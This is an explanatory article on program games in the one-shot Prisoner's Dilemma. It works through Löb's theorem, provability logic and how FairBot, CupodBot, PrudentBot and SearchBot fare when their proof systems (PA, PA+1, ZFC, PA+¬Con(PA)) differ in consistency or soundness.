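# How agents should reason when a counterpart's proof system might be inconsistent

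## Programs that read each other's code, and what a proof system can say about itself

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the source code of the other player's program as input and then chooses an action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s because players whose programs can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts they will not.

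Some of these programs look for a formal proof of what their counterpart, the other program in the game, will do, and choose their action according to whether such a proof exists. The outcome therefore depends on what the proof system can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent proof system above a modest strength can prove its own consistency. So if two programs both reason in ordinary arithmetic, neither can prove within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent. This matters because an inconsistent system proves everything, including that a counterpart will cooperate when it will not. Gödel's limit changes what the programs do in some matches but not in others.

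### The game and four programs

The usual test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), and there is no later round in which to retaliate. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point whatever the counterpart does. Players who choose without information about each other therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

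That argument fails once the players submit programs, because the counterpart's action can now depend on the code it reads. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses this setting, as does most of the work on the subject. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, as *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves, but they are no longer the only one.

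The oldest cooperative example is a program that compares its counterpart's source code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found it in the 1980s. No program can take advantage of it, but it is very brittle because an extra comment in the code is enough to turn cooperation into defection. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) points out that Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory, so the two programs would have defected against each other.

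A better program would look at what its counterpart does and ignore how its author happened to write it. The obvious way is to run the counterpart's code and see. But if both programs do this, each runs the other running the first, and neither ever finishes. One repair is to add chance: Oesterheld describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its counterpart and copies the action, so that the chain of simulations ends sooner or later. The other repair is to replace running the code with proving things about it. Four programs are enough to get started, two of which ignore their input and two of which look for proofs:

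```
CooperateBot(X):
    return C

DefectBot(X):
    return D

FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = C":   return C
    else:                            return D

CupodBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(CupodBot) = D":  return D
    else:                            return C
```

X is the counterpart's source code, and "X(FairBot) = C" is the statement that X cooperates when its input is FairBot's code. PA is Peano Arithmetic, the standard proof system for the whole numbers. FairBot and CupodBot can both refer to themselves without circularity, because a standard technique lets a program contain a copy of its own code.

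*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) introduces FairBot and credits the central result about it to Vladimir Slepnev. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) introduces CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", and limits the length of the proofs it searches. Without a limit, a search for a proof that does not exist would never stop. LaVictoire and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a given statement has a proof. This idealisation simplifies the logic.

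FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that its counterpart cooperates. If PA proves only true statements, the counterpart does cooperate in those cases, so FairBot never gets the payoff of 0. Barasz and colleagues call a program with this property unexploitable. Under the same assumption, CupodBot defects only against counterparts that defect, so it never gets the payoff of 3. When each program meets its own copy, FairBot reaches mutual cooperation and CupodBot does not. Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect CupodBot to reach mutual cooperation more easily because it is the nicer of the two.

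### Statements about proofs

The axioms of PA are the basic rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, together with mathematical induction. A proof in PA is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. Gödel coded such lists as numbers, which makes "the number n codes a proof of φ" a statement about numbers that PA can express. The symbol □φ stands for the statement that some number codes a PA proof of φ. Statements about what a program does when it reads a given piece of code translate into arithmetic in the same way, which is why PA can prove things about FairBot.

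Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □φ from "PA proves φ", which are easy to confuse. "PA proves φ" is a claim that people make about PA from outside, while □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can appear as a line in a PA proof. If PA is sound, the two agree in truth value, but PA may be unable to prove that they do, and most of what follows depends on that.

The symbol ⊥ stands for some fixed contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0", so □⊥ states that PA proves a contradiction. A proof system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, so ¬□⊥ states that PA is consistent. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, since a system can prove false things without contradicting itself.

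PA+1 is PA with ¬□⊥ added as an axiom. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the statement that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds the consistency of PA+2, and so on. PA+1 proves a contradiction exactly when PA proves □⊥, so "PA+1 is consistent" is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. In general, PA+k is PA plus the negation of ⊥ with k boxes in front of it. Anyone who thinks that PA is sound has reason to accept the whole series, because adding a true axiom to a sound system gives another sound system.

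### Provability logic, Löb's theorem and Gödel's theorem

Reasoning about □ follows a few rules, and the logic made up of them is called GL, for Gödel and Löb. On top of ordinary propositional logic it has the following:

1. If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
2. PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
3. PA proves □φ → □□φ.
4. PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The first rule holds because a proof of φ can be coded as a number, and PA can verify by calculation that the number codes a proof of φ. The second holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding one line gives a proof of ψ. The third is the first rule carried out inside PA, and proving it in full takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. The third rule also follows from the fourth, so many presentations omit it. In 1976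 Robert Solovay proved that these rules yield every general fact about provability that PA can prove and that can be written with □ and the propositional connectives. We can therefore calculate with □ instead of reasoning about actual proofs.

The fourth rule is Löb's theorem in the form in which PA itself proves it. Martin Löb's result of 1955 reads:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ amounts to "if PA proves φ, then φ is true". Löb's theorem shows that PA proves this statement only when it also proves φ. This is surprising, because one might expect a decent proof system to prove the statement for every φ.

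The proof uses a sentence S that refers to its own provability. A standard result, the diagonal lemma, guarantees a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → φ). In words, S is equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". Suppose now that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. S → (□S → φ), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □S → □(□S → φ), by the first two rules.
3. □S → (□□S → □φ), by the second rule again.
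4. □S → □□S, by the third rule.
5. □S → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □S → φ, from line 5 and the assumption.
7. S, because line 6 is what S is equivalent to.
8. □S, by the first rule.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares this to an old trick for proving that Santa Claus exists, which starts from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". The trick leads to paradox because it uses truth. If we replace truth with provability, the same steps prove a theorem, but line 6 needs an extra assumption.

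Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows easily from Löb's theorem. In the form that matters for program games, the theorem is that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves ¬□⊥. In propositional logic, this is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which is the assumption of Löb's theorem with ⊥ in place of φ. So PA proves ⊥.

The same argument works for PA+1, PA+2 and every later system in the series. Each one proves the consistency of those before it, and none proves its own unless it is inconsistent. (A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence in any case, as the textbook chapter observes, because an inconsistent system has such a proof too.)

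Gödel's theorem also gives the standard example of a system that is consistent but not sound. The system is PA with an added axiom, □⊥, the false statement that PA is inconsistent. If the enlarged system led to a contradiction, PA would prove ¬□⊥, and by Gödel's theorem PA would then be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, the enlarged system is too.

### Two FairBots

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. That looks like an infinite regress, in which a proof about the first program needs a proof about the second, which needs a proof about the first, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a FairBot with a limit on proof length would do against a copy of itself. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that it would find no proof and defect.

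They were wrong. Let φ be the statement "FairBot(FairBot) = C". FairBot is defined to cooperate with its copy if PA proves φ. This follows from the code alone, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ. The proof that FairBot looks for therefore exists, so both copies cooperate and each gets 2.

Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection had seemed just as coherent, because their code makes defection the default. FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate, so Löb's theorem applies to the statement that it cooperates. CupodBot instead cooperates by default and needs a proof in order to defect. If φ is "CupodBot(CupodBot) = D", the code again gives □φ → φ, Löb's theorem gives φ, and two CupodBots defect against each other for 1 each. CupodBot therefore does worse against its own copy than FairBot does, even though its default is to cooperate.

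In this first proof the two players run the same program and so must act alike. Barasz and colleagues call that a tidy logical accident, and they prefer an argument that doesn't use it. Take two FairBots by different authors, perhaps in different programming languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The second program cooperates if PA proves A, so PA proves □A → B. The first cooperates if PA proves B, so PA proves □B → A. From this circle the argument runs as follows:

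1. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two implications.
2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how either program is written, so it avoids the brittleness of the program that compares source code. Within limits, the two programs can even use different axioms. Researchers have since confirmed this kind of reasoning using proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. Duclaux and colleagues formalised the length-limited programs in Lean 4, and cite a 2026 library by Berns that covers the unlimited ones.

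Still, the proof leaves many people unsatisfied, because it is hard to picture a player going through it and deciding to cooperate. A restatement of fairness from 2026 does better. In it, a player betrays its counterpart if it defects even though PA proves that the counterpart will cooperate. A fair player cooperates exactly when PA proves that its counterpart won't betray it. If p is the player's cooperation and q the counterpart's, this condition is p ↔ □(□p → q), which James Payor had suggested earlier. Suppose both players are fair in this sense. If PA proves p, then it also proves the weaker statement □q → p, which is what the counterpart requires in order to cooperate. So □p → q holds, meaning that the counterpart never betrays the player. PA can prove this too, so □(□p → q) holds, and the player cooperates. This argument does not use Löb's theorem, but part of the proof that the new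 definition agrees with the old one does. The first three rules of GL are enough to show that a player who meets Payor's condition cooperates exactly when PA proves that the counterpart does. Löb's theorem is needed for the converse, that the original FairBot meets Payor's condition.

### Computing outcomes by height

Finding the right Löb argument for each pair of programs is slow, but there is a mechanical method for programs like FairBot. Barasz and colleagues call a program a modal agent if its action depends only on whether certain statements about its counterpart's actions are provable. A match between two modal agents gives two equations. Each has one program's cooperation on the left and, on the right, a formula in which every mention of the other program's action is inside a box. *A primer on provability logic* sets out the theorem that such equations always have a solution and that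 any two solutions are provably equivalent. Two members of Barasz's group wrote a program that finds these solutions, and the group used it to check the examples in their 2014 paper.

The method can also be done by hand. Picture a chain of possible worlds with heights 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting up from the bottom. Every statement about the match is true or false at each height. "And", "or" and "not" work as usual within a single height, and there is one special rule:

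> □φ holds at a height when φ holds at every lower height.

A box therefore never looks sideways or up. Once the values below a given height are known, the values at that height follow, and one can fill in the whole chain from the bottom. (This is also why two solutions of the same equations cannot disagree.) Height 0 has nothing below it, so □φ holds there for every φ whatsoever, including ⊥. The first few consistency statements come out like this:

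| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ (PA is inconsistent) | true | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ (PA+1 is inconsistent) | true | true | false | false |
| □□□⊥ (PA+2 is inconsistent) | true | true | true | false |

Height 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent. At height 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At height 2, PA+2 is the first inconsistent system, and so on. If PA is sound, every system in the series is consistent, so none of these cases is the real one. They are possibilities that PA cannot rule out, and at greater heights more of the consistency statements are true.

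PA proves a statement exactly when it holds at every height in the chain. PA+k proves it exactly when it holds from height k upwards, since the extra axiom of PA+k is true at just those heights. What actually happens in the match is given by the value the statement has at all large enough heights. Such a value always exists. A boxed statement □φ is true up to and including the first height at which φ fails, and false above it, so it changes at most once. A formula made of finitely many boxed statements can therefore change only finitely often. LaVictoire and colleagues note that for every pair of programs in their paper, some PA+n settles how the two act. In the chain, n is the height by which the statements describing both programs' actions have stopped changing.

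In this picture, ¬□⊥ fails at height 0, so PA doesn't prove it, which is Gödel's second theorem. Löb's theorem becomes ordinary induction. Suppose □φ → φ holds at every height. At height 0, □φ is automatically true, so φ is true there. That makes □φ true at height 1, so φ is true at height 1, and the same step works at each height after that.

The same induction applies to two FairBots. Each cooperates exactly when □ of the other's cooperation holds. At height 0 both boxes hold, so both cooperate. At every greater height, both have cooperated at all lower heights, so both cooperate again. Mutual cooperation holds at every height, so PA proves it, as the Löb argument also shows. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with it at every height and gets 2, when defecting would have earned 3.

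Against DefectBot, FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so "DefectBot cooperates" is equivalent in PA to a contradiction, and FairBot's cooperation is equivalent to □⊥. The first row of the table shows that □⊥ is true at height 0 and false at every height above it. So FairBot in fact defects, as it should, and both programs get 1. PA can't prove that FairBot defects, because of the exception at height 0, but PA+1 can.

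In ordinary words, PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, PA would be inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, no such proof exists, FairBot's search fails, and FairBot defects. Anyone who accepts PA will find this argument trivial, but it relies on PA's consistency, which PA cannot prove and PA+1 has as an axiom. Barasz and colleagues call this difference between the two systems "essential". It doesn't affect the payoffs of FairBot or DefectBot, but it matters to a third program whose decision depends on a proof of how FairBot treats DefectBot, because a search in PA will not find one.

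When FairBot meets CupodBot, the exception at height 0 does reach the payoffs. FairBot cooperates if PA proves that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless PA proves that FairBot defects. Filling in the chain from the bottom gives:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates | true | false | false |
| CupodBot cooperates | false | true | true |

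At height 0 every search succeeds, so FairBot finds a proof of cooperation and CupodBot finds a proof of defection. From height 1 upwards neither search succeeds, because each would have to prove a statement that is false at height 0. Both programs therefore fall back on their defaults: FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. PA cannot prove that CupodBot cooperates without first proving that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent PA would also prove that FairBot defects, and CupodBot would act on that proof. Critch and colleagues had conjectured this outcome for the versions with a limit on proof length, and Duclaux and colleagues proved it in 2026 for one proof system.

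## Two FairBots with different axioms: whose consistency has to be trusted

In every match so far, both programs looked for their proofs in PA. Two authors who work separately may well choose different systems. One of them might prefer ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, because almost all of modern mathematics follows from them, including the consistency of PA. But ZFC assumes much more than PA. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, and ZFC can prove it only if ZFC is inconsistent. So someone who is certain of PA can reasonably doubt ZFC.

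Suppose plain FairBot meets a FairBot over ZFC, which cooperates exactly when ZFC proves that its counterpart cooperates. The two programs can cooperate even if plain FairBot's author does not trust ZFC, so this kind of cooperation is also open to people who disagree about the foundations of mathematics.

### The circle with two proof systems

Let T be any system that proves everything PA proves, such as PA+1 or ZFC. (ZFC is about sets, but there is a standard way to translate statements about numbers into statements about sets.) Write □ᵀφ for the statement of arithmetic that T proves φ, and keep □φ for PA. Let A be the statement that plain FairBot cooperates with FairBot over T, and B the statement that FairBot over T cooperates with plain FairBot. PA proves each of these lines:

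1. □B → A, from the code of plain FairBot.
2. □ᵀA → B, from the code of FairBot over T.
3. □A → □ᵀA, because T proves whatever PA proves.
4. □A → B, from lines 2 and 3.
5. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 4.
6. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
7. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 5 and 6.
8. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

Only line 3 is new compared with the match between two plain FairBots. PA has to prove line 3, not just have it be true, because Löb's theorem needs line 7 to be a theorem of PA. PA can prove line 3 because a simple recipe turns any PA proof into a T proof, and PA can prove that the recipe always works. Wherever the PA proof uses an axiom of PA, the recipe inserts T's proof of that axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the same principle, called monotonicity, as an axiom of a logic with two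 boxes, one for PA and one for a stronger kind of provability.

PA proves B, so plain FairBot finds that proof and cooperates. PA also proves A, so T does too, and FairBot over T cooperates as well, so each gets 2.

None of the eight lines says that T is consistent, let alone that its theorems are true. If someone found a contradiction in ZFC tomorrow, the proof would still stand and the two programs would still cooperate. An inconsistent T proves A along with everything else, so FairBot over T would find its proof even more easily. (It would also find a proof that DefectBot cooperates, but that is its own author's problem.)

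The match between FairBot and CupodBot went differently because PA would have had to prove that a search fails, which generally requires proving that some system is consistent. Two FairBots only need proofs that certain searches succeed, and inconsistency can't make a successful search fail.

### Why each author needs to trust only one system

Whether a FairBot is safe to submit is a separate question from whether two FairBots cooperate. Plain FairBot is unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates only when PA proves that its counterpart cooperates. This argument does not depend on the counterpart's proof system, so it covers counterparts that use ZFC, use an inconsistent system, or prove nothing at all. Duclaux and colleagues derive the safety of FairBot with a limit on proof length from soundness in the same way, although in their framework both programs search in a shared system.

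Similarly, the safety of FairBot over ZFC depends on ZFC. The author who chose ZFC risks ZFC proving something false about a counterpart, but plain FairBot's author doesn't. Each author has to trust only the proof system in their own program.

Other programs do behave differently depending on a FairBot's axioms. A comment on the online post *Is there only one FairBot?* gives FairBot over PA+1 as an example of a FairBot that is not equivalent to the plain one. PrudentBot, which also looks for a proof that its counterpart defects against DefectBot, cooperates with plain FairBot but defects against FairBot over PA+1.

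### A weaker system in common

In the proof above, one of the two systems contains the other. Barasz and colleagues remark that this isn't necessary. Two FairBots cooperate if there is some third system S that meets three conditions:

- Löb's theorem holds for S.
- Each FairBot's system proves everything that S proves.
- S itself proves that this is so.

To see why, let □ in the eight lines mean "S proves". Line 3 is needed once for each program, to show that the system the program searches also proves what S proves. The other steps work as before. S proves A ∧ B, so both FairBots' systems prove it too, and both searches succeed. When plain FairBot meets FairBot over ZFC, S is PA.

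S can also be much weaker than PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rules of GL hold for a system called IΔ₀+EXP. This system allows mathematical induction only for statements in which every "for all" and "there exists" has an upper limit, and it adds an axiom that 2^x exists for every x. So two programmers could disagree about sets, and about much of arithmetic, and still have enough in common for their FairBots to cooperate.

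The two FairBots can even use systems that contradict each other. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA). PA+¬Con(PA) instead adds □⊥ to PA, and is the standard example of a system that is consistent but not sound. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots over these two systems still cooperate, since both systems contain PA.

It is easy to check this by heights. A system made by adding an axiom to PA proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the axiom implies the statement. Let p be the cooperation of FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA), and let q be the cooperation of FairBot over PA+1. Their code then gives:

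- p ↔ □(□⊥ → q)
- q ↔ □(¬□⊥ → p)

At height 0 there are no lower heights, so both boxes hold and both programs cooperate. At height 1, p is true because □⊥ → q holds at height 0, where q is true. Similarly, q is true at height 1 because ¬□⊥ → p holds at height 0, where ¬□⊥ is false. The statement □⊥ → q also holds at every height above 0, because □⊥ is false there, so p is true at every height. Then ¬□⊥ → p holds at every height, so q is true at every height too, and PA proves both p and q.

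The calculation also shows how two systems that contradict each other can prove the same statement. For statements built from boxes, PA+¬Con(PA) proves whatever holds at height 0, while PA+1 proves whatever holds at height 1 and above. These heights don't overlap, but mutual cooperation holds at every height, so both systems prove it.

### A consistent system that gets its FairBot exploited

FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) does well against other FairBots, and its proof system is consistent if PA is. This might suggest that a FairBot needs no more than a consistent system to be safe. The following program shows otherwise:

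```
SearchBot(X):
    if PA proves a contradiction:   return C
    else:                           return D
```

SearchBot ignores its counterpart. If PA is consistent, its search for a contradiction in PA fails, and it defects against everyone, like DefectBot. But PA+¬Con(PA) has an axiom saying that PA proves a contradiction, and "SearchBot cooperates" follows from that axiom in a line or two. FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) finds this proof and cooperates. It gets 0, and SearchBot gets 3.

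The same FairBot defects against DefectBot, as it should. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so PA+¬Con(PA) proves it too, and a consistent system cannot also prove that DefectBot cooperates. SearchBot and DefectBot always act the same way, but FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) treats them differently because it relies on proofs from a system with a false axiom. That system describes height 0, where every search in PA succeeds. For programs like those in this section, this FairBot therefore cooperates exactly with the counterparts that would cooperate if all their searches succeeded. This works well with other FairBots, but SearchBot defects against it.

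Plain FairBot is safe against SearchBot, but not merely because PA is consistent. The values by height are:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 and up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot cooperates | true | false | false |
| Plain FairBot cooperates with SearchBot | true | true | false |
| FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) cooperates with SearchBot | true | true | true |

Plain FairBot cooperates with SearchBot exactly when PA proves its own inconsistency (□□⊥). At height 1, PA is consistent but does prove this, and SearchBot exploits plain FairBot too. If PA is sound, height 1 is not the real situation and plain FairBot defects, but its author is relying on more than PA's consistency.

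### Which claims consistency protects

Consistency rules out some kinds of false theorem. Suppose a consistent system that contains basic arithmetic proves that a certain search never succeeds. If the search did succeed, it would do so after a finite number of steps, and the system could prove this by reproducing those steps as a calculation. It would then have proved a contradiction, which a consistent system cannot do, so the search never succeeds.

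*Hilbert's Programme* (Harrison, 1996) explains that David Hilbert's plan for the foundations of mathematics relied on this argument. Hilbert wanted to justify the use of infinite sets by proving that the formal systems that use them are consistent. Fermat's Last Theorem shows what this would have achieved. The theorem states that whole numbers of a certain kind do not exist, and anyone can check a particular set of numbers by calculation. If a consistent system proves the theorem, then the theorem is true, whatever one thinks of the infinite sets in the proof.

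If a program is sure to halt, a consistent system with basic arithmetic also cannot prove a false claim about what it returns. Suppose the program returns D. Its run is a finite calculation, so any system with basic arithmetic can prove that it returns D. If the system is consistent, it therefore cannot prove that the program returns C.

The argument fails for the claim that a search will succeed. If that claim is false, the search runs forever without finding anything, and no finite calculation shows this. A system can therefore prove the false claim without contradicting itself. For example, PA+¬Con(PA) proves, for each number, that it does not code a PA proof of a contradiction, but also proves that some number does. Logicians call such a system ω-inconsistent. Harrison calls a system 1-consistent if every statement it proves of the form "there is a number such that ..." is true, provided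 that calculation can settle whether any given number meets the condition. Such a system never proves that a search succeeds when it doesn't.

A program that cooperates when a search succeeds, as SearchBot does, is the kind that can exploit a FairBot whose system is only consistent. CupodBot can't exploit this FairBot, because it cooperates when a search fails. Proving that CupodBot cooperates means proving that a search never succeeds, and a consistent system can prove such a claim only if it is true.

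1-consistency is also enough for programs that combine several searches. Suppose FairBot's system T proves that such a program cooperates, but the program defects. If any of the program's searches succeed, T can prove that they do by reproducing their steps. T can then prove from the code that if all the other searches fail, the program defects. Since T also proves that the program cooperates, it proves that at least one of the other searches succeeds. But they all fail, and since several searches can be combined into one, T has proved that a failing search succeeds, so it is not 1-consistent.

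A FairBot over a 1-consistent system is safe against every program that acts on the results of finitely many proof searches, which includes all the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues. No weaker condition guarantees this, because if a system T falsely proves that some search succeeds, a program that cooperates only when that search succeeds will exploit FairBot over T.

Soundness guarantees this property and much more, so Levine states FairBot's safety under a narrower assumption, that PA proves only true facts about the outputs of the programs in question. A player could reject many of a system's other theorems and still have no reason to fear using it in a FairBot. However, PA can prove neither Levine's assumption nor its own 1-consistency, because 1-consistency implies consistency.

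A program that runs on an actual computer has to stop at some point, and this changes how much its counterpart's author has to assume. Patrick LaVictoire, a co-author of the 2014 paper by Barasz and colleagues, announced it online with a description of a FairBot that looks only at proofs below a fixed length. He wrote that this FairBot cooperates only mutually "if our proof system is consistent". That is correct as long as the counterpart is sure to halt too. If SearchBot can search forever, the proof that it cooperates is so short that FairBot's own limit doesn't rule it out. Suppose instead that SearchBot gives up after checking every PA proof of up to a billion symbols. If PA is consistent, SearchBot now halts and returns D, and PA+¬Con(PA) can prove this by checking the same proofs one by one. PA+¬Con(PA) still proves that PA contains a contradiction somewhere, but no longer that SearchBot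 will find it, so FairBot over PA+¬Con(PA) defects and gets 1.

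## PrudentBot: defecting because the counterpart might be inconsistent

Plain FairBot gets 2 points against CooperateBot, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to collect this extra point while still cooperating with FairBots and with copies of itself. It succeeds, except that it defects against some FairBots that plain FairBot cooperates with, because PrudentBot cannot prove that their proof systems are consistent.

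### The two conditions

A program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot by considering only whether each cooperates with it. If PA proves that a program cooperates with FairBot, PA can also prove that FairBot's search succeeds and that FairBot therefore cooperates back. "FairBot cooperates with this program" is then a theorem of PA, as is "CooperateBot cooperates with this program", and PA proves any two theorems equivalent. A modal agent that considers only its own match therefore acts the same way in both cases. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves such an agent cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that it cooperates with CooperateBot.

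The two counterparts do differ in how they treat DefectBot, since CooperateBot cooperates with it and FairBot doesn't. PrudentBot uses this difference:

```
PrudentBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(PrudentBot) = C"
       and PA+1 proves "X(DefectBot) = D":   return C
    else:                                    return D
```

PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. It uses FairBot's condition for cooperating and adds a second condition, which can only turn cooperation into defection.

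To write the conditions in symbols, let p be the statement that PrudentBot cooperates with X, q the statement that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and d the statement that X cooperates with DefectBot. Since PA+1 is PA with the axiom ¬□⊥, PrudentBot's code becomes:

> p ↔ □q ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬d)

### CooperateBot, FairBot and a second PrudentBot

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so q and d are true at every height and the first condition always holds. The second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥, the statement that PA+1 is inconsistent. This is true at heights 0 and 1 and false from height 2 upwards, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets 0. PA+2 is the first system in the series that proves PrudentBot defects, because if PA+1 were inconsistent, it would prove that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, and PrudentBot would cooperate.

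DefectBot meets the second condition at every height, since it defects against everyone, including a copy of itself. The first condition holds only at height 0, where PA proves everything. So PrudentBot defects, both get 1, and PA+1 can prove that PrudentBot defects. Other PrudentBots rely on that proof.

FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot only at height 0, so d is equivalent to □⊥. The second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which holds at every height because every statement implies itself. Only the first condition is left, so the match is the same as one between two FairBots, with p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p. Both programs cooperate at every height, and each gets 2.

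When PrudentBot meets a copy of itself, d is again equivalent to □⊥, because PrudentBot treats DefectBot just as FairBot does. The second condition holds at every height, and the first leads to mutual cooperation by Löb's theorem.

Two other programs, CupodBot and CIMCIC, pass the second condition. CupodBot finds a proof that DefectBot defects, and so defects against it. PrudentBot then acts towards CupodBot as FairBot does, so it defects and gets 3, while CupodBot gets 0. CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues introduced, cooperates when PA proves "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates". Oesterheld proves that PrudentBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other.

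PrudentBot has more trouble with the program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its counterpart and copies the action. This program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε even if every proof system involved is consistent. Oesterheld therefore changes the second condition so that PA+1 need only prove that the counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, for example, both players get 2 with a threshold of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.99, PrudentBot defects, and the average payoffs fall to 1.1 for PrudentBot and 0.95 for its counterpart.

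### Why the second search uses PA+1

It would be simpler to run both searches in PA, but PrudentBot would then defect against its own copy. Both versions cooperate with DefectBot only at height 0, so for either of them to meet the second condition, the chosen system has to prove ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. PA+1 has this as an axiom, but PA does not prove it. The values by height are:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 and up |
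|---|---|---|
| Either version cooperates with DefectBot | true | false |
| Second condition holds for a copy, searching in PA | true | false |
| Second condition holds for a copy, searching in PA+1 | true | true |
| The version with PA in both places cooperates with its copy | true | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with its copy | true | true |

The version with PA in both places also defects against plain FairBot, for the same reason. It gets 1 in both matches, so it gains a point against CooperateBot but loses a point against each program it was meant to cooperate with.

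Oesterheld's general explanation is that FairBot, PrudentBot and CIMCIC would all cooperate with everyone if PA were inconsistent, so PA cannot prove that any of them defects against anyone. Any test that requires one of these programs to defect against somebody therefore has to assume that PA is consistent.

### A FairBot over PA+1

Suppose PrudentBot's counterpart is FairBot over PA+1. PA+1 is sound if PA is, so this is a good FairBot. It defects against DefectBot and cooperates with other FairBots. Plain FairBot gets a payoff of 2 against it, but PrudentBot gets only 1.

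PrudentBot's second condition requires PA+1 to prove that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. If PA+1 were inconsistent, the FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot, because it would find a proof of anything it looked for. A proof that the FairBot defects would therefore also show that PA+1 is consistent. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot's second search fails and PrudentBot defects. The FairBot also defects, because PA+1 does not prove that PrudentBot cooperates.

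The height calculation gives the same result:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA+1 cooperates with DefectBot | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot over PA+1 | true | true | false | false |
| FairBot over PA+1 cooperates with PrudentBot | true | true | true | false |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false |

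The axiom ¬□⊥ rules out height 0 but not height 1, where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At height 1, FairBot over PA+1 cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does. PrudentBot defects because PA+1 cannot exclude this case, so the second and fourth rows of the table agree at every height.

PrudentBot's programmer may be certain that PA+1 is consistent, and chose it for one of the two searches. That certainty doesn't help PrudentBot, because the bot acts on what PA+1 proves, and PA+1 does not have its own consistency as an axiom.

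The comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* that mentions this FairBot describes the same failure in a slightly different program, which cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that its counterpart cooperates. This program also cooperates with DefectBot exactly if PA+1 is inconsistent. According to the comment, PrudentBot defects against it because cooperating would require PA+1 to prove its own consistency. A reply adds that the program is unexploitable, but PA+1 cannot prove this because it cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against a safe program because it has no proof of one small part of that safety.

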